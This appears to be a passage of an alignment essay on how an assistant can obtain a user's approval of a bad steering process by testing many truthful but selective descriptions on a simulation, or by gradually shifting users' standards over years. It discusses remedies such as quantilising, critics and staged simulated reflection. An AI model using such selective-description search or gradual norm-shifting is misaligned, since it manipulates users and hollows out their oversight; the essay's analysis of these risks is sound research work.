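Seeking endorsement can be dangerous even if the assistant never lies. Suppose a company requires its assistant to describe its method to Ben and get his approval before steering him. The method is bad, and he would reject it if he knew all the facts that mattered to him. Every description the assistant considers is accurate but leaves something out. Of these descriptions, 5 per cent would win his approval, so picking one at random gives the assistant a 5 per cent chance of a yes.

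Now let it test descriptions on a good simulation of Ben and show the real Ben only one that works. If the descriptions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n would win his approval is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For comparison, suppose that 60 per cent of equally selective descriptions of a fair process would win his approval.

| Descriptions tried | Chance of finding an approved one: bad process | Fair process |
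|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% |

Ben's approval has lost most of its value as evidence that a process is good. If half of all processes are bad and the assistant tries one description of each, about 8 per cent of the processes he approves are bad. If it tries 50 descriptions of each, about 48 per cent are. Both cases look the same to Ben, because he reads one truthful description and answers one question.

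Real descriptions share many of the same facts, so 50 of them may be worth only ten independent ones. That would still give a bad process a 40 per cent chance of being endorsed. Making Ben more careful gives limited protection, because the assistant can easily try more descriptions. If only one description in a thousand could fool him, the assistant would need about 2,560 attempts to get back to a 92 per cent chance. This search can happen without anyone programming it, because training a system on how often people say yes favours the descriptions that get a yes.

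The wording of the question offers more room for search. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied whether changing the question could bring people's stated preferences closer to the assumptions of a system that learns from them. One rewording improved what the system learned, while another did not do so consistently. The researchers used rewording to make learning more accurate, and noted that other phrasings might influence people more. A company could test phrasings for a less helpful purpose.

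Demski suggests a partial remedy called quantilising. The assistant would rank the descriptions by their chance of approval and pick one at random from, say, the best half, rather than always using the top one. This would raise the bad process's chance of approval from 5 per cent to 10, because a tenth of the descriptions in its best half would succeed. The fair process would always pass, because more than half of its descriptions succeed. Picking from the best tenth would give the bad process a 50 per cent chance. In general, picking at random from the best fraction q makes any kind of description at most 1/q times as likely as picking from the whole pool would, so a little searching does little harm if the original pool is honest.

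An opponent could also add one true fact before Ben answers, to test whether the description was detailed enough. If the opponent overturned four in five of the approvals, only 1 per cent of descriptions would still win Ben's approval. But an assistant that could predict the opponent too would find at least one such description among 50 about 40 per cent of the time. It would be better to settle the description before anyone knows how Ben will respond to it, or to have somebody else write it. At the least, Ben should learn how many descriptions the assistant tried, since that is a fact about the process and would probably change his answer.

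### Shifting the standard

All this assumes that Ben's standards are fixed, but over several years a system could change the standards by which he and everyone else judge a description. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, worries about this in designing AI with motives loosely modelled on human ones. Byrnes looked for a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition solid enough to give to a powerful AI, and suspects none exists.

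Byrnes argues that people say someone was manipulated when they attribute that person's action to someone else's free will, which they picture as uncaused. The better a system can predict people, the less use it will have for that picture, because it can identify what causes their desires. Byrnes adds that people call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't, which is why there are books on how to win friends but not on how to manipulate people into liking you.

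This is less of a problem for process endorsement than for some alternatives. Ben's objection to the assistant has causes, like everything else about him, but it is still his. One commenter similarly points out that deception can be described without free will, as one party spreading falsehoods and another acting on them in a way that serves the first party's preferences.

Byrnes's other argument applies directly to an AI that learns which influences people consider acceptable and avoids the rest. Byrnes agrees that people should judge influences in advance, not in hindsight. But if the AI also has a goal of its own, it might move towards that goal by gradually changing what people accept, while counting each step as helpful advice. For example, Ben's assistant might begin by announcing its views on meat at the start of every chat. A year later it might mention them only in the settings,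 and a year after that only if someone asks. Each year's users would approve of that year's change because they had got used to the last one. The assistant would end up steering people secretly with their permission, although the first year's users would have rejected the whole sequence.

The company could keep the first year's answers and hold the assistant to them, but keeping them forever would lock in that year's mistakes, as happened with Bob. It could also ask people who have never used the assistant, though they may become hard to find. A limit on total influence would also help, since it would apply to the combined effect of steps that look harmless separately.

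Byrnes considers several other solutions. The AI researcher Max Harms has suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for moving people's values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replies that such an AI could still say that a shop is closed, which changes someone's plans, but shouldn't tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs, which might change how much they care about pigs. The penalty would stop Ben's assistant, but it would also stop an AI from doing what the campaigner did openly in Ana's group.

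Another option is an AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting. Byrnes thinks it would be a poor teacher, because explaining something new requires caring whether the listener understands. A commenter proposes a narrower aim: the AI tries to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without aiming at any particular conclusion. For example, a company could reward an assistant if Ben can accurately state both sides of the argument about meat, without measuring what he eats. The assistant would still choose which arguments to explain, but it would have no reason to prefer the ones that convert him.

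John Wentworth, replying to Byrnes, gives a reason to expect that manipulation has a natural definition after all. A general intelligence probably solves hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones and assigning each to a part of itself. One part could often do its job better by overwriting another part's goal. If the parts did this constantly, the whole would never finish anything complicated, so any working intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that different minds would converge on much the same solution, but he admits that his argument doesn't identify it.

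Byrnes answers that the human mind has no such separate parts. Someone hurrying to dry a wool sweater before going out doesn't shrink it on the highest heat, because the wish to look nice stays in the back of their mind. Another reply points out that people quite often lose sight of the larger goal. Byrnes's version suggests an AI that keeps people's wishes in mind and drops any idea that would offend them, but such an AI could still change what offends them.

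Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the solution may not carry over to people. A part of a mind gets its goal from the larger task, so there is a record of the goal and a clear way to tell whether something has overwritten it. Nobody assigned Ana her view of animals, and she was still forming it when she joined the group. A rule that protected her existing goals from interference would have stopped that view from developing.

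### When the person who reflects is simulated

An AI could simulate a change in a person's values instead of causing it. Yudkowsky's extrapolation proposal might work this way in practice, and Carroll and colleagues classify it under preferences that the designers consider correct. A simulated Dora would read, argue and sleep properly for what seemed to her like years, and the AI would act on her conclusions while the real Dora went about her week.

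This has an advantage over the retreat because the real Dora keeps her original values and can use them to judge both the procedure and its result. Emil could likewise find out, without leaving Sam, how he would feel after a month as a contented reader. But he wouldn't remember the month and would have only a report of it written by the AI.

The search problem therefore returns, because the AI can also search among simulations. Since Dora's conclusions may depend on accidents such as her mood, an AI could run 50 simulations and present the one whose conclusions the real Dora was most likely to accept. Her approval would mean little unless somebody had fixed the number of simulations and the method for combining them before the first one began, and she knew both.

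How an AI combines them can change what it should do. A comment on Byrnes's post tentatively describes an idea from the research group ARC Theory, on which an AI acts only if a person's possible future selves, taken together, would like the action. These selves include the ones who would exist if it acted differently. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would fail this test, because most of the selves who never saw it would hate the world it led to. In a harder example, one powerful experience would make someone care more about cats, and nothing would make them care more about dogs. How far the AI should move towards cats then depends on how much weight it gives to the selves who had the experience. The sister retreats raise the same problem in Dora's case.

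The simulated Dora could object along the way if the AI told her she was a simulation and stopped when she asked. She can't give an informed answer about the process without knowing this, but knowing it may make her reflect differently from the person she is supposed to represent. Her approval at the end is self-ratification. Byrnes doubts that the end is well defined, since a person with unlimited time to think might go mad, and wonders how many people would reach true beliefs even under ideal conditions.

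That leaves the real Dora to approve the process, and she can't approve all of it at the start. She can sensibly ask for more sleep, better facts and the strongest arguments on each side, but she has no opinion about stages of reflection she can't imagine. Yudkowsky's requirement to extrapolate people as they would wish therefore gives no guidance about those stages. She could instead authorise a short stretch of reflection at a time. After each one, she would hear from her simulated self and from somebody paid to find fault, then decide whether to continue. Listening to them would change her a little, but openly and at her own pace.

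Demski's related suggestion is to train a fast system to predict where a slow, trusted way of thinking would lead. Dora could test it by sometimes doing the slow thinking herself and comparing the results. This works only for questions she can finish thinking through, and she would most want the fast system for the ones she can't. Once she can no longer follow the reports, her permission to continue depends on how well the earlier stages went.

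Yudkowsky's proposal covers everyone, so billions of people would have to answer, and some would refuse to let an AI simulate them. Someone would need a rule for combining their answers before the extrapolation began, and people as they are now would have to endorse that rule.
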